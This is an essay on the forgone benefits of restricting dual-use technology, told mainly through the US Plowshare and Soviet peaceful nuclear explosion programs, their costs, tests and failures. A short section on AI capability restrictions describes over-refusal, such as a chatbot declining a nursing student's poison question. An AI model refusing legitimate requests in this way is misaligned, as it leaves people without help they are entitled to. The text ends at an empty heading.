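# Forgone benefits when dual-use technology is restricted for security reasons: peaceful nuclear explosions and AI

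## What is lost when a dual-use technology is restricted

Dual-use technology can serve civilian purposes but can also be used for weapons or other serious harm. Governments restrict it to keep the harmful uses rare, but this usually stops some harmless uses too. Regulators call what people would have gained from those harmless uses forgone benefits. Peaceful nuclear explosions are the most complete historical example. Between the early 1960s and the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosives to dig craters, free natural gas and hollow out storage caverns. Both countries gave up the practice, and a 1996 treaty would ban it for all countries if it entered into force. Companies and governments now restrict some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) for security reasons, which also leads to forgone benefits.

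On December 10, 1967, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran both the country's nuclear weapons work and its civilian nuclear work, exploded a nuclear device 4,227 feet under northwestern New Mexico. The blast had the force of 29,000 tons of TNT (29 kilotons), roughly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb. The AEC wanted to fracture sandstone so dense that little of the natural gas in it flows to a well, a technique engineers call gas stimulation. According to the Department of Energy's *Gasbuggy, New Mexico, Site* (2021), the explosion vaporized rock and left a cavity with cracks running outward from it. The broken rock overhead then fell in, forming a column of rubble where the planners meant gas from the cracks to collect.

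Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* reports that the El Paso Natural Gas Company wrote to weapons scientists at Livermore, California, in 1957 to ask whether nuclear explosives could raise gas output, and that ten years later the company sponsored a test jointly with the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of the Interior. The test, Project Gasbuggy, was a serious attempt to use a device from a weapons laboratory for an ordinary civilian job. It freed more gas than nearby conventional wells did, but the gas was radioactive and El Paso never managed to sell it, according to *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* by the science writer Hannah Pell (2023).

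### Proliferation, separability and substitutes

The security objection to a technique like this is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people. A country that acquires a nuclear explosive for its gas fields could also use it as a weapon.

How far that objection applies depends on separability, the degree to which a government can allow a peaceful use without also spreading or improving the dangerous one. Separability is high in medicine, where a hospital can treat patients with radioactive isotopes and learn nothing about building a bomb. It was low for nuclear excavation and gas stimulation, because the tool and the weapon were nearly the same object. Pell notes that the AEC even placed its peaceful explosions under its division of military application.

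A substitute provides the same benefit without the restricted technology. Gas companies already had some in the 1960s, such as pumping acid into limestone to dissolve a path for the gas. A substitute need not resemble what it replaces. A railway, a bigger ship, or an existing canal might substitute for a new ship canal.

### Three amounts that people call "the loss"

People debating restrictions often confuse what promoters promised, what the technology would have delivered, and what people lose after switching to the best alternative. These can differ enormously. In a hypothetical case, promoters of a new drilling technique promise $500 million a year, but it would have earned $80 million a year after all costs, including cleanup. Ordinary methods will earn $30 million a year from the same fields. A ban on the technique therefore costs $50 million a year, a tenth of what the promoters will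 claim.

The forgone benefit is only that last amount, the net value people would have gained from a use that a restriction prevents, compared with the best alternative left to them. If ordinary methods would have earned $90 million, for example, drillers would have had no reason to adopt the new technique, and the forgone benefit of banning it would be zero. If a substitute arrives thirty years late, people still lose the benefit for those thirty years.

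Gas stimulation shows how wide the gap can be. A December 1966 item that Science News reprinted in *50 years ago, nuclear blasting for gas boomed. Today it's a bust* raised the prospect of "huge quantities of natural gas" from paired underground blasts. By 1974 the program had cost about $82 million, and the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site, reports an estimate that 25 years of gas sales would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that, or about $12 million to $33 million. The estimate weakens the economic case for gas stimulation but does not fully settle it, because it compares revenue with development costs, which a mature industry would have spread over many hundreds of wells. It is harder to estimate what a later, routine well would have earned.

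### Why these losses are hard to see and easy to invent

A nuclear test that goes wrong is easier to notice than the loss of a canal that was never dug. The first American peaceful nuclear explosion, Project Gnome, took place near Carlsbad, New Mexico, in December 1961 before several hundred people, including reporters and guests from 13 nations. Minutes after the shot, a radioactive cloud came out of the shaft, and workers had to close the exit road for a time and wash down cars. A shipping company that would have saved a few days' sailing through a canal may not know that it lost anything, and the loss is spread among so many shippers and customers that none has much reason to complain.

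Drug regulation has the same asymmetry. An official who approves a drug that kills people will hear from their families, but patients who might have been saved by a drug the official held back rarely learn of it. Officials who are blamed for visible harm but not for invisible losses have a constant incentive to restrict too much.

Forgone benefits are also easy to exaggerate because no one can observe them. A project that was never built has no cost overruns and no contaminated gas, so people who want to build it can claim whatever value suits their case. The promoters of nuclear explosions had a motive to exaggerate, because the AEC had a legal duty to encourage civilian nuclear industry as well as to regulate it. The physicist Edward Teller, who led the Livermore laboratory when the program began, told an Alaskan audience in 1959, "If your mountain is not in the right place, just drop us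 a card."

Project Ketch is a smaller and better example. In 1967 the Columbia Gas company and the AEC proposed using a 24-kiloton device to blast a gas storage chamber under a state forest in central Pennsylvania. Columbia stressed the benefits to the local economy but gave few details, and neither partner committed to running the site after the experiment. One local newspaper ran the headline "If Successful, 'Ketch' will Employ 2 to 4 Men." Columbia withdrew in 1968, after a petition with 4,600 signatures and a public meeting at which questions went on for more than three and a half hours. Since nobody built the chamber, there is no direct proof of whether Pennsylvania lost cheap gas storage or escaped an expensive failure.

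There is indirect evidence of what was lost. Another country may have gone ahead with the technology, as the Soviet Union did with peaceful nuclear explosions. Engineers may have found another way to do the job, at a recorded cost. Companies spending their own money may have continued or withdrawn, and their decisions are often more informative than anything the promoters wrote.

### From nuclear explosives to AI models

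The AEC approved Plowshare, its program of peaceful nuclear explosions, in 1957 and announced it in June 1958, but a moratorium on nuclear testing stopped all explosions that autumn. Testing resumed in September 1961, and Plowshare used 35 nuclear explosives in 27 tests, from Gnome that December to the last shot in May 1973. The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) of 1963 allowed only underground explosions. The Soviet Union ran its own program from 1965 to 1988. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for promises that included access to peaceful uses. The Nevada National Security Site says Plowshare ended with the 1975 fiscal year, while Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dates the official termination to 1977. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, but has not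 entered into force.

An AI capability restriction is a rule or company decision that keeps some people from using a particular AI ability, or keeps anyone from building it. A company may train its chatbot to decline questions about growing dangerous viruses, or run a second program that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. It may give the ability only to vetted users, which is called trusted access, or decide not to release the model at all. A government could go further and forbid developers to create the ability. What people forgo also varies. A nursing student who asks about a poison may get no answer because the question resembles one a poisoner would ask. Refusing a legitimate request because it looks like a dangerous one is called over-refusal. The student can probably find the answer in a textbook, but a vaccine laboratory that loses a capable AI research assistant may have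 no substitute.

### How American regulators count forgone benefits

US agencies face this question whenever they propose a ban. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives them guidance in Circular A-4 on how to analyze the costs and benefits of a major regulation. OMB issued the circular in 2003 and replaced it with a much longer version in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The executive order behind that change directed OMB to reinstate the text of September 17, 2003 (Federal Register 2025), which is the version now in force (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

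Under the 2003 text, the cost of a rule includes the benefits that people give up because of it. For a ban on a product such as a drug or a food additive, this means the product's net benefit after allowing for substitutes. When an agency repeals a safety rule, its analysts also use "forgone benefits" for the accidents and illnesses that the rule would have prevented. A fair comparison counts any benefits forgone by imposing a restriction and any forgone by removing it.

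The benefit of a security rule is a catastrophe that does not happen, which is even harder to measure than the value of a canal that was never dug. When an agency cannot put a benefit in dollars, the circular recommends break-even analysis, in which the analyst asks how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. For a security restriction, the answer is the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would justify the restriction's cost.

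In the invented drilling case, the ban costs $50 million a year. Suppose the technique could also help someone cause a disaster that does $100 billion in damage. Dividing the cost by the damage gives 0.0005, so the ban is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 2,000. If that chance was 1 in 1,000 to begin with, the ban would have to at least halve it. Under the promoters' inflated estimate of $500 million, the ban would have to lower the chance by 1 in 200. That is five times the entire risk, so even a ban that eliminated the risk would wrongly appear not to be worth its cost.

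Break-even analysis is useful mainly because it turns a vague dispute about whether security is worth the forgone benefits into a narrower one about whether a particular reduction in risk is believable. Someone still has to judge whether a ban would halve the risk, and to choose a figure for the harm the disaster would do.

Several conventions in the 2003 circular also affect the result of such a count. According to Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, the default discount rate, which analysts use to convert future gains and losses to present values, is 7 percent a year in the 2003 text and 1.7 percent in the draft. A dollar of benefit fifty years away is worth about 3 cents today at 7 percent and about 43 cents at 1.7 percent. The choice of rate therefore greatly affects the weight given to a canal meant to last a century, and it matters just as much for a catastrophe that may be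 decades away. The 2003 text centers the analysis on citizens and residents of the United States, with effects abroad reported separately. Harm to a country that loses access to a technology because Washington fears its spread would therefore be left out of the main total, and might not be reported at all. The standard method also adds up dollars regardless of who gains or loses them. Cordes would keep the total unweighted and show the distribution next to it.

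The procedure doesn't cover much of what matters here. It applies only to agency regulations, so nobody has to prepare an analysis of a treaty or of a company's decision to make its model refuse certain questions. The 2025 order, which also tells agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for every new one, exempts regulations that concern national security. The circular's concepts still apply to such restrictions, but outsiders have to do the calculations.

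Weighing the restrictions on peaceful nuclear explosions requires estimating what the canals, wells and caverns would have been worth after realistic costs, and how much of that value people later got by other means. It also requires knowing why the benefits never came. No treaty stopped El Paso from selling Gasbuggy's gas, and Plowshare closed some two decades before diplomats finished the CTBT. A good part of what the planners hoped for may therefore have failed for reasons unrelated to arms control, and it would be a mistake to attribute that part of the loss to the restrictions. The rest has to be compared with how much proliferation the restrictions prevented, given that states had other routes to a bomb. A full assessment would also identify who bore the losses, who may include the companies that put money into the tests, the people who lived near the sites, and the states that gave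 up nuclear weapons partly on a promise of peaceful explosions that never came.

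## What American planners promised and what the tests delivered

Plowshare's planners hoped to use nuclear explosions in two ways. A shallow explosion would throw out earth to make canals, harbors and mountain passes. A deep one would leave the surface intact and shatter the rock below, so that companies could extract gas, oil or copper from it or store gas in the gaps. The AEC paid economists to estimate what these uses would be worth, and some of the estimates can be checked against its tests.

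### How shallow and deep explosions work

*General Report on the Economics of the Peaceful Uses of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explained both techniques before pricing them. Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, and Klaus-Peter Heiss wrote it in 1967 at Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, New Jersey.

A nuclear explosive releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. The heat vaporizes the device and the nearest rock, leaving a round cavity full of hot gas at very high pressure. A shock wave moves outward, melting the closest rock, crushing the rock beyond it and cracking the rock beyond that. Meanwhile, the gas expands the cavity.

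If the explosive is deep enough, the weight of the rock above stops the cavity from growing. The gas cools, and molten rock runs to the bottom and hardens into glass that traps most of the radioactive material. As the pressure falls, the roof caves in. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so the rubble gradually fills the space and the collapse stops, often a few hundred feet up. Engineers called this column of rubble a chimney. The gaps between its blocks add up to about the volume of the original cavity, and cracks run from the chimney into the surrounding rock.

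When the explosive is buried nearer the surface, the shock wave reaches the open air and reflects back down while the cavity is still growing. This relieves the pressure above the cavity, so the gas expands upward, lifts the ground into a dome and bursts through it. At the depth where a given explosive makes its largest crater, about half of the rock falls back into the hole and the rest lands around it. Some radioactive gas and dust escape through the broken dome.

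### Why large explosions looked cheap

In May 1964 the AEC published the prices it expected to charge once it was making peaceful explosives in quantity. A 10-kiloton device would cost $350,000, and a 2-megaton device (equivalent to 2 million tons of TNT) would cost $600,000, or 1.7 times as much for 200 times the energy. Most of the price covered the expense of building a device of any size, and the fuel for an extra kiloton of fusion energy cost only about $100. Morgenstern and Heiss fitted a curve to the AEC's prices in which the charge in dollars equals 241,300 + 108,700 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons), so each tenfold increase in yield adds $108,700. Chemical explosives offered no such saving at larger yields. Matching the 10-kiloton device with the cheapest kind, a mix of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, would have cost more than $700,000, and matching the 2-megaton device would have taken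 200 times as much explosive.

Morgenstern and Heiss cautiously assumed that a crater's width and depth each grow with the fourth root of the yield, so its volume grows with the three-quarter power. A 1-megaton explosion would then dig about 32 times as much earth as a 10-kiloton one. The device and the hole to put it in would cost $689,000 instead of $374,000, so each cubic yard would cost about one-seventeenth as much. The table compares these direct costs with the study's lowest estimates for ordinary machinery, in cents per cubic yard.

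| Material | Ordinary machinery | 10 kilotons | 100 kilotons | 1 megaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose sediment | 30 | 30 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Sandstone | 40 | 51 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Hard rock (basalt) | 72 | 85 | 21 | 5.0 |

At 10 kilotons the nuclear method at best matched bulldozers and dredges, and its whole advantage lay in larger explosions.

The nuclear cost figures exclude safety. An official at the Nevada Test Site put the average safety cost of a 10- to 20-kiloton experiment at about $500,000. Adding that to a 10-kiloton shot in loose sediment raises the cost from 30 cents to 70 cents a cubic yard. Morgenstern and Heiss expected the safety cost to fall below $100,000 when crews repeated the same job many times, and they thought it would hardly rise with yield. If so, it would add little to the cost per cubic yard of very large shots.

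However, the large explosions that planners were counting on for savings were also the hardest to fire safely, and so the least likely to be permitted. They shake buildings over a wider area, and the upper atmosphere can bend their blast waves back down onto windows more than a hundred miles away. Morgenstern and Heiss wrote that the two cheapest canal routes might well need explosions too large to fire safely.

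### What the forecasts assumed

The most ambitious forecast was for oil shale, a rock that gives off oil when heated. The richest American deposits lie in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming. Operators would shatter the shale with deep explosions, light the top of each chimney of broken rock, blow in air to keep the fire moving and collect the oil that the heat drove out. Morgenstern and Heiss thought this could become an industry with an annual output of $10 billion to $15 billion, producing oil at a quarter to a half of the cost at the time. Bringing one area about the size of the Nevada Test Site into full production might take up to 30,000 nuclear explosions.

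Nobody had ever burned shale in a nuclear chimney, and the estimates depended heavily on guesses. The main calculation assumed that operators would recover 75 percent of the oil and could push air through the rubble at low pressure. Across four cases, the estimated cost of the air compressors ranged from 13 cents to $1.59 per barrel of oil. The highest figure was more than the $1.25 a barrel that companies hoped to reach by mining shale in the ordinary way.

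The headline forecast for gas was also more optimistic than the detailed figures. In *The Economic Potentials of Natural Gas Production Stimulation by Nuclear Explosions*, Heiss (1967) wrote that the technique would add at least 18 years to the country's gas supply and possibly more than 55. But he and Morgenstern also calculated the profit or loss from four hypothetical wells, assuming a gas price of 15 cents per thousand cubic feet and a discount rate of 6 percent a year. At the costs of the time, three of the four would have lost money even with high production. The worst, a 10-kiloton shot in the sandstone that Gasbuggy later tested, would have lost at least $660,000, and still about $160,000 if drilling became cheaper and the AEC gave the explosive away. Only a well in the richest field, in western Colorado, would have made a profit, estimated at between $604,000 and $1.57 million. None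 of the four calculations included the cost of removing radioactivity from the gas.

The study suggested that nuclear explosions could open up 350 million tons of copper in low-grade American ores, when the country used about 1.5 million tons a year. In one method, a deep explosion would break up the ore, and acid trickling through the rubble would dissolve the copper. Leaching the ore this way would recover perhaps 50 percent of the metal, against 86 percent for ordinary mining, so it could not compete on good ore. Copper sold for 38 cents a pound and ordinarily cost 15 cents to produce, so a conventional mine earned 0.86 × (38 − 15), or 19.8 cents, for every pound of copper in the ground. Leaching would earn only 19 cents even if production cost nothing.

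Leaching therefore made sense only for ore too poor for ordinary mines. In one example, with ore containing 0.3 percent copper, the cost of leaching was so close to the 20 cents a pound of new conventional production that only about $115,000 per explosion remained for safety. Morgenstern and Heiss doubted that this would be enough. They found larger explosions in richer ore more promising. They also favored using shallow explosions to strip the earth off a deposit, which would produce copper for about 10 cents a pound, compared with a national average of 15.5 cents.

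The largest construction project American planners considered was a sea-level canal across Central America, which ships could cross without locks. Digging one of the routes with machines meant moving about 5.3 billion cubic yards of earth, while all the earthmoving in the United States came to about 1 billion a year. The nuclear plan called for 250 to 300 explosives, ranging from 100 kilotons to 10 or 15 megatons. Morgenstern and Heiss also discussed burying the charges in advance, so that if an enemy destroyed the Panama Canal, crews could relax the safety rules and blast a new one within days.

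They named many benefits but did not count them, such as larger ships, new harbors, cheaper transport for heavy industry, and independence from foreign oil and copper. They also left out most of the harm to people along the canal route, including damage to the landscape and the cost of moving families away. These omissions make the study a poor guide to whether a canal was worth building at either price. It compared two costs of digging, which shows only how much a government would save if it had already decided to dig.

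The study anticipated one point in the later debate about restrictions, arguing that "the main safety costs in Plowshare are, in this sense, the foregone benefits" of every project that safety rules would exclude. It gave no figure for that loss either.

### The cratering tests

The U.S. Department of Energy's official history, *Plowshare Program*, lists the purpose and yield of all 27 tests. Fifteen of them, more than half, served mainly to develop better explosives. Six were excavation experiments, three were meant to release natural gas, two tested ways to place explosives, and Gnome had several aims. None of the tests resulted in a canal, a harbor or a producing gas field.

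Gnome was a 3-kiloton explosion in a bed of salt. The AEC wanted to see whether engineers could recover heat and useful isotopes from the cavity, which was up to 170 feet wide and 80 feet high. It planned a second explosion, Project Coach, at the same site to make rare heavy elements, and fired two preparatory tests in Nevada. Technical problems and environmental concerns delayed Coach for years before the AEC canceled it.

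Sedan, in July 1962, was the most impressive excavation test. A 104-kiloton device buried 635 feet deep in loose Nevada sediment made a crater 1,280 feet wide and 320 feet deep, moving about 7.5 million cubic yards of earth. The Mathematica figures imply that a shot of that size would move about 7 million cubic yards at a direct cost of roughly half a million dollars. The study came out five years after Sedan, so the match is not an independent check of its method, but the test showed that a single explosion could move earth on the promised scale.

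Canal builders would also have to cut through rock, where the results were less predictable. In 1964 Sulky, a 92-ton nuclear shot in basalt, pushed up a mound 21 feet high and left no crater. The next year Palanquin (4.3 kilotons) dug a crater 238 feet wide. In 1968 Cabriolet released about half as much energy as Palanquin in the same kind of rock and made a crater 360 feet wide. Cabriolet was buried 170 feet deep and Palanquin 280 feet, which suggests that crater size depended heavily on choosing the right depth.

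Two more tests in 1968 gave better support to the canal idea. For Buggy, engineers lined up five explosives of about 1 kiloton each, 150 feet apart, and fired them together. The craters merged into a ditch 855 feet long, 254 feet wide and 65 feet deep. Schooner, a 30-kiloton test, then dug a crater 852 feet wide in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash.

Schooner was the last excavation test. By then the AEC had shown that a row of explosions could dig a trench and that a single large explosion could dig a big hole in soft ground. But the canal plans included explosions of 10 megatons, more than 300 times the yield of Schooner and almost 100 times that of Sedan, in wet tropical rock unlike any in the Nevada desert. The AEC proposed two more experiments, Sturtevant and Yawl, to extend its data toward the canal's yields and rock types, but carried out neither.

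### The gas tests

For gas, the planners needed to know how large a chimney an explosion would make and how far the cracks would run. Heiss used a formula that engineers had fitted to 46 earlier explosions:

R = C × W^(1/3) ÷ (ρh)^(1/4)

Here R is the radius of the chimney in feet, W the yield in kilotons, ρ the density of the overlying rock, h the depth in feet, and C a number that depends on the type of rock. Heiss thought C was at least 325 for formations that hold gas or water. He expected the chimney's height to be about five times its radius.

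For Gasbuggy, the formula with Heiss's value of C predicts a chimney about 200 feet wide and 500 feet high. The actual chimney was 160 feet by 335 feet, according to the Department of Energy's history, which is less than half the predicted volume. The next test, Rulison, used a 40-kiloton explosive at 8,425 feet near Grand Valley, Colorado, in September 1969. The formula predicts a chimney of 188 feet by 471 feet, but the reported one was 140 feet by 270 feet, about a third of the predicted volume. Heiss had warned that his value of C was uncertain, and a value of about 270, which suits ordinary dry rock, fits both tests better.

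The cracks mattered more than the chimney because most of the gas would have to flow through them. Heiss supposed that they would reach four chimney radii sideways and seven upward, and called these numbers educated guesses. An equation in his report shows why the cracks were so important. The flow into a gas well is proportional to permeability, which is how easily gas moves through the rock, but depends only logarithmically on the well's width. The flow is inversely proportional to ln(Re/Rw), where Re is the radius of the area the well drains and Rw is the radius of the well.

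An ordinary well might have a radius of three inches and drain 160 acres, a circle with a radius of about 1,490 feet. The logarithm of the ratio of those radii is 8.7. Replacing the well with a chimney 80 feet in radius lowers it to 2.9 and triples the flow. If the cracked rock out to 320 feet lets gas through as freely as the rubble does, the logarithm drops to 1.5 and the flow becomes almost six times as large. At 15 cents per thousand cubic feet, a well producing 250,000 cubic feet a day, which Heiss treated as the limit for a "dry" well, earns about $13,700 a year. Six times that is $82,000 before running costs, and output declines over time. The explosive alone would cost $350,000 or more, so the technique needed gas-rich rock and cracks that reached a long way.

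In the Rio Blanco test of May 1973, the AEC and its industrial partner detonated three 33-kiloton explosives in one hole near Rifle, Colorado, at depths of 5,840, 6,230 and 6,690 feet. They wanted to break through several layers of gas-bearing sandstone at once and join the three chimneys into one column. Production tests later indicated that the chimneys had not joined. The Department of Energy still considers gas stimulation technically feasible, in the sense that explosions did break the rock and free gas.

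### Tritium

The gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A fusion explosion makes a lot of it, and neutrons from any nuclear explosion can make more underground. Natural gas is mostly methane, and a tritium atom can replace one of the four hydrogen atoms in a methane molecule. The new molecule behaves almost exactly like ordinary methane, so normal gas treatment does not remove it. Most of the other radioactive elements stay in the melted rock or are easy to remove as dust.

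Morgenstern and Heiss proposed flushing the chimney by letting out at least two chimney volumes of gas, which should carry away about 95 percent of the contamination. Operators would then mix the gas that came later with clean gas from other wells. But flushing meant burning gas in the open air at the well, which wasted some of the product and released its tritium near the people who lived there. Designers could have reduced the tritium by using fission instead of fusion, but fission leaves more of the other radioactive products. They also needed a slim device, because a wide hole two miles deep is very expensive to drill.

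Gas companies had little reason to accept even a small amount of tritium, because the gas was no better than the ordinary gas they bought from many other wells. Some households burned gas in kitchen stoves with no chimney, which would have released the tritium into the room as water vapor. The dose might have been tiny, especially after dilution, but the companies would have had to explain it to every customer. A discount could not have helped much, because the full price at the well was only 15 cents per thousand cubic feet. State agencies in Colorado and elsewhere in the West also objected to the tritium.

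### The canal commission and the closing account

Congress ordered a study of a sea-level canal in 1964, and the Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission began work the next year. It considered two routes in Panama and one in Colombia, and reported to the president on December 1, 1970. The commission found nuclear excavation unproven after nine years of tests, but did not find it impossible or too expensive. It advised the government not to base any decision about canals on the expectation that nuclear digging would be available. The commissioners were still "confident that someday nuclear explosions will be used" for enormous earthmoving projects, and recommended more research.

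The official account of the gas program is harsher, estimating that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of the $82 million spent by 1974. Repaying the whole sum would have taken about 50 to 140 wells under the assumptions of the one profitable case in the Mathematica study. All of those wells would have needed unusually rich rock, cracks as long as Heiss hoped, and customers willing to buy the gas. By 1974 the tests had given little reason to expect any of these conditions to become routine.

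### Why the program ended

Cost drove away many of the companies and governments that had shown interest. A group of about 20 oil companies studied a nuclear test in oil shale, Project Bronco. Their representative negotiated a contract with the government in 1968, but the companies did not accept it. Kennecott Copper proposed an experiment in Arizona, then reconsidered because of copper prices and a shortage of money. Australia and the United States dropped a plan for a nuclear harbor on Australia's northwest coast in March 1969 because it did not make economic sense. The treaties of the time did not prevent a first underground test for any of these projects, and the harbor plan was dropped before any treaty question had to be settled.

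A company might withdraw from a test even if the technique has value. Morgenstern and Heiss pointed out that a test's results help every firm in an industry, so each firm would like someone else to pay for the test. A project can therefore benefit the country by more than it costs and still be a bad investment for any single company. Continental Oil may have reasoned this way when it left a proposed gas test in Colorado in 1969. It complained about the cost of drilling deeper than planned, but it also expected Gasbuggy and Rulison to answer many of its questions. These shared benefits were a good argument for public funding of the first tests. The argument is weaker for the years after Rio Blanco, when the results of three gas tests were available and no company was ready to pay for commercial wells by itself.

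Public opposition also grew. It had already helped stop Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbor in Alaska. Before Schooner, people worried that the explosion might dry up wells or set off an earthquake, and Coloradans objected to burning off radioactive gas at Rulison and Rio Blanco. The Department of Energy considers the lack of public and congressional support the most important reason Plowshare's engineering projects did not go ahead. It adds that Congress was unlikely ever to approve a commercial venture between the government and the gas companies.

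In November 1974 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to forbid nuclear explosions unless a statewide vote approved them. The amendment came a year and a half after the last test, so it did not cause the earlier projects to fail. But it closed off the program's most valuable remaining ground. The only hypothetical well that was profitable at current costs was in western Colorado, as was much of the best oil shale. Wyoming, Utah and New Mexico remained legally open, but El Paso Natural Gas never carried out its next test, which it had planned for Wyoming in late 1972 or early 1973.

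Environmental law had less effect. Opponents of Rulison sued to stop the AEC from burning off the gas, but in March 1970 a federal judge ruled that the burning posed no threat to public health and could proceed. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, made federal agencies publish the likely environmental effects of major projects. The requirement added work and gave opponents better information, but the AEC still fired Rio Blanco in 1973.

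The LTBT of 1963 allowed deep explosions that kept their debris underground, so it did not prevent gas stimulation, shale oil or copper leaching. But it banned sending debris across a border, which was a serious obstacle to a canal through Panama or Colombia. The AEC still fired five excavation tests in Nevada after the treaty, though political caution may have slowed them. Morgenstern and Heiss wrote in 1967 that the government had money for the most important experiments, which needed only "a green light." Three excavation tests followed in 1968. A separate American-Soviet treaty on peaceful explosions came too late to affect Plowshare, which ended eleven months before the two governments signed it in May 1976.

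Finally, other methods were improving. Gas companies were developing hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid. In 1971 and 1972 engineers in Arizona used about 2,000 tons of ammonium nitrate to break up copper ore for leaching, as Kennecott had wanted to do with a nuclear device. Neither method left tritium in the product or required the AEC's permission for a nuclear explosion.

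Security did restrict gas stimulation indirectly. The AEC announced the program and published most of its results, but it kept the designs of the explosives secret because they were so close to those of weapons, and no private company could build or fire such a device. A competitive industry might have made slimmer and cheaper devices, but the poorest well in the Mathematica study lost money even with a free explosive, and cheaper devices would not have persuaded households to accept tritium. Security restrictions therefore account for very little of the benefit lost in gas stimulation. They probably account for little of the loss in shale oil and copper leaching as well, but nobody tested either one with a nuclear explosive, so the size of that loss is a guess.

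The case for blaming security restrictions is strongest for canals and harbors. The debris rule was a direct obstacle to the largest project, and the experiments that might have shown whether it would work never took place. An estimate of the benefits lost from excavation should therefore attribute some of the loss to the treaty, but not all of it, because the cheapest canal routes might have required explosions too large to fire safely even without the treaty.

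## What the Soviet program delivered by going further

The Soviet Union tested several uses that American planners had priced but never tried, including storage caverns, ore breaking and a canal cut through waterlogged ground. Its program ran from January 1965 to September 1988, ending fifteen years after the last Plowshare shot, and five applications reached industrial use. It is the nearest thing to a comparison case, so if the United States gave up something valuable, there should have been signs of it in Soviet oil fields and gas plants.

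The ministry that built Soviet nuclear weapons ran the program, while the ministries for geology, gas, oil and other industries sponsored most of the explosions. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) counts 122 explosions for 13 applications, grouped here by purpose. Nordyke once directed a research center at Livermore, and most of the study's results come from Russia's atomic energy ministry.

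| Purpose | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Seismic sounding of the deep crust | 39 |
| Storage cavities in salt | 25 |
| Oil and gas stimulation | 21 |
| Making heavy elements | 13 |
| Reservoirs, canal and dams | 10 |
| Closing runaway gas wells | 5 |
| Developing methods for making cavities | 3 |
| Breaking ore | 2 |
| Waste disposal | 2 |
| Preventing gas bursts in a coal mine | 1 |
| Testing how a cavity muffles an explosion | 1 |

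Other sources give a total of 124. The official Russian list, *Испытания ядерного оружия и ядерные взрывы в мирных целях СССР* (Андрюшин, Богдан and colleagues, 1996), includes two tunnel explosions, in 1971 and 1974, at the Semipalatinsk weapons test site in Kazakhstan. Those shots tested a way of blowing radioactive debris down a tunnel, and Nordyke leaves out trials of technique at the test sites. A seismological list from IRIS (2001) has only the 117 explosions fired away from the test sites. The official list also has 32 tests to develop the explosives themselves, which some writers add to reach 156. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* uses 124 but describes all such totals as approximate.

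### Sounding the deep crust

Geologists used more of the nuclear explosions than anyone else. An underground explosion sends out waves that bend and reflect where the rock changes, so their arrival times at distant instruments reveal the layers below. The Ministry of Geology had already used chemical explosives this way to map the structure of the crust to a depth of 30 or 40 kilometers.

From 1971 the ministry fired nuclear explosives of 2.3 to 22 kilotons, typically three or four along a line 1,500 to 4,000 kilometers long. Crews placed hundreds of portable seismometers along each line, many by helicopter. The stronger signals revealed structure 200 to 300 kilometers down.

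According to the atomic energy ministry, the data confirmed about 20 gas deposits in Siberia. This claim is hard to accept in full. The Soviet gas fields where engineers used nuclear explosives were no more than about 4 kilometers deep, well within reach of ordinary surveys, and the word "confirmed" leaves unclear how much geologists already knew. Nordyke expects the main value to be scientific, but the scientific benefits came slowly because the Ministry of Geology kept the data to itself for years and had little computing power to analyze them.

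### Storage cavities in salt

A large cavity in salt can stay open without its roof falling in. As in other rock, the melt runs to the bottom and hardens with most of the radioactive material inside it, and the space above can store gas or liquid.

The gas industry wanted underground cavities to store gas condensate, a valuable liquid fuel that comes up with natural gas. At the big fields north of the Caspian Sea, the condensate contained hydrogen sulfide, which corrodes steel, so storing it above ground required expensive pressure tanks. In 1970, a 2.3-kiloton explosion near Orenburg made a cavity of 11,000 cubic meters that stayed in use for 18 years. Two larger explosions at a nearby field made cavities that operators used from 1974 until 1993, when they suspended use for repairs and decontamination.

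Engineers then made 15 cavities near Astrakhan between 1980 and 1984. More than half a million people lived in the city, so the engineers kept most of the explosions to 8.5 kilotons and fired them a few minutes apart to limit the shaking. Seven of the cavities took condensate, two took waste and six stayed empty in reserve. According to Soviet reports, the cavities let the gas plant start significantly earlier than conventional storage would have, but the reports don't give the number of months gained or their value.

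In 1987 operators noticed that the six empty cavities were shrinking. With no stored fluid pushing back against the salt, the cavities lost up to 40 percent of their volume. The walls broke up, water entered five of the cavities, and the operators sealed all six. At Azgir, the site in Kazakhstan where engineers had developed the method, water got into five of the ten cavities. The roof of another, made by a 103-kiloton explosion, collapsed to the surface and left a crater 500 meters wide. The two sites together lost 12 of 25 cavities.

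Flooding wastes the storage space. The water also dissolves the radioactive salt at the bottom and can contaminate whatever the operators store above it. The atomic energy ministry said no radioactive brine had reached the surface at Astrakhan, but the Russian academician A. Yanshin reported radioactive springs there.

A third field, Karachaganak in Kazakhstan, got six cavities in 1983 and 1984. One leaked, and ten years later operators were still preparing four of the others for use. Of the 23 cavities at the three fields, only nine had stored condensate by the mid-1990s. The ministry's total of more than 800,000 cubic meters of storage therefore greatly overstates how much the gas industry benefited from the cavities.

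### Oil and gas

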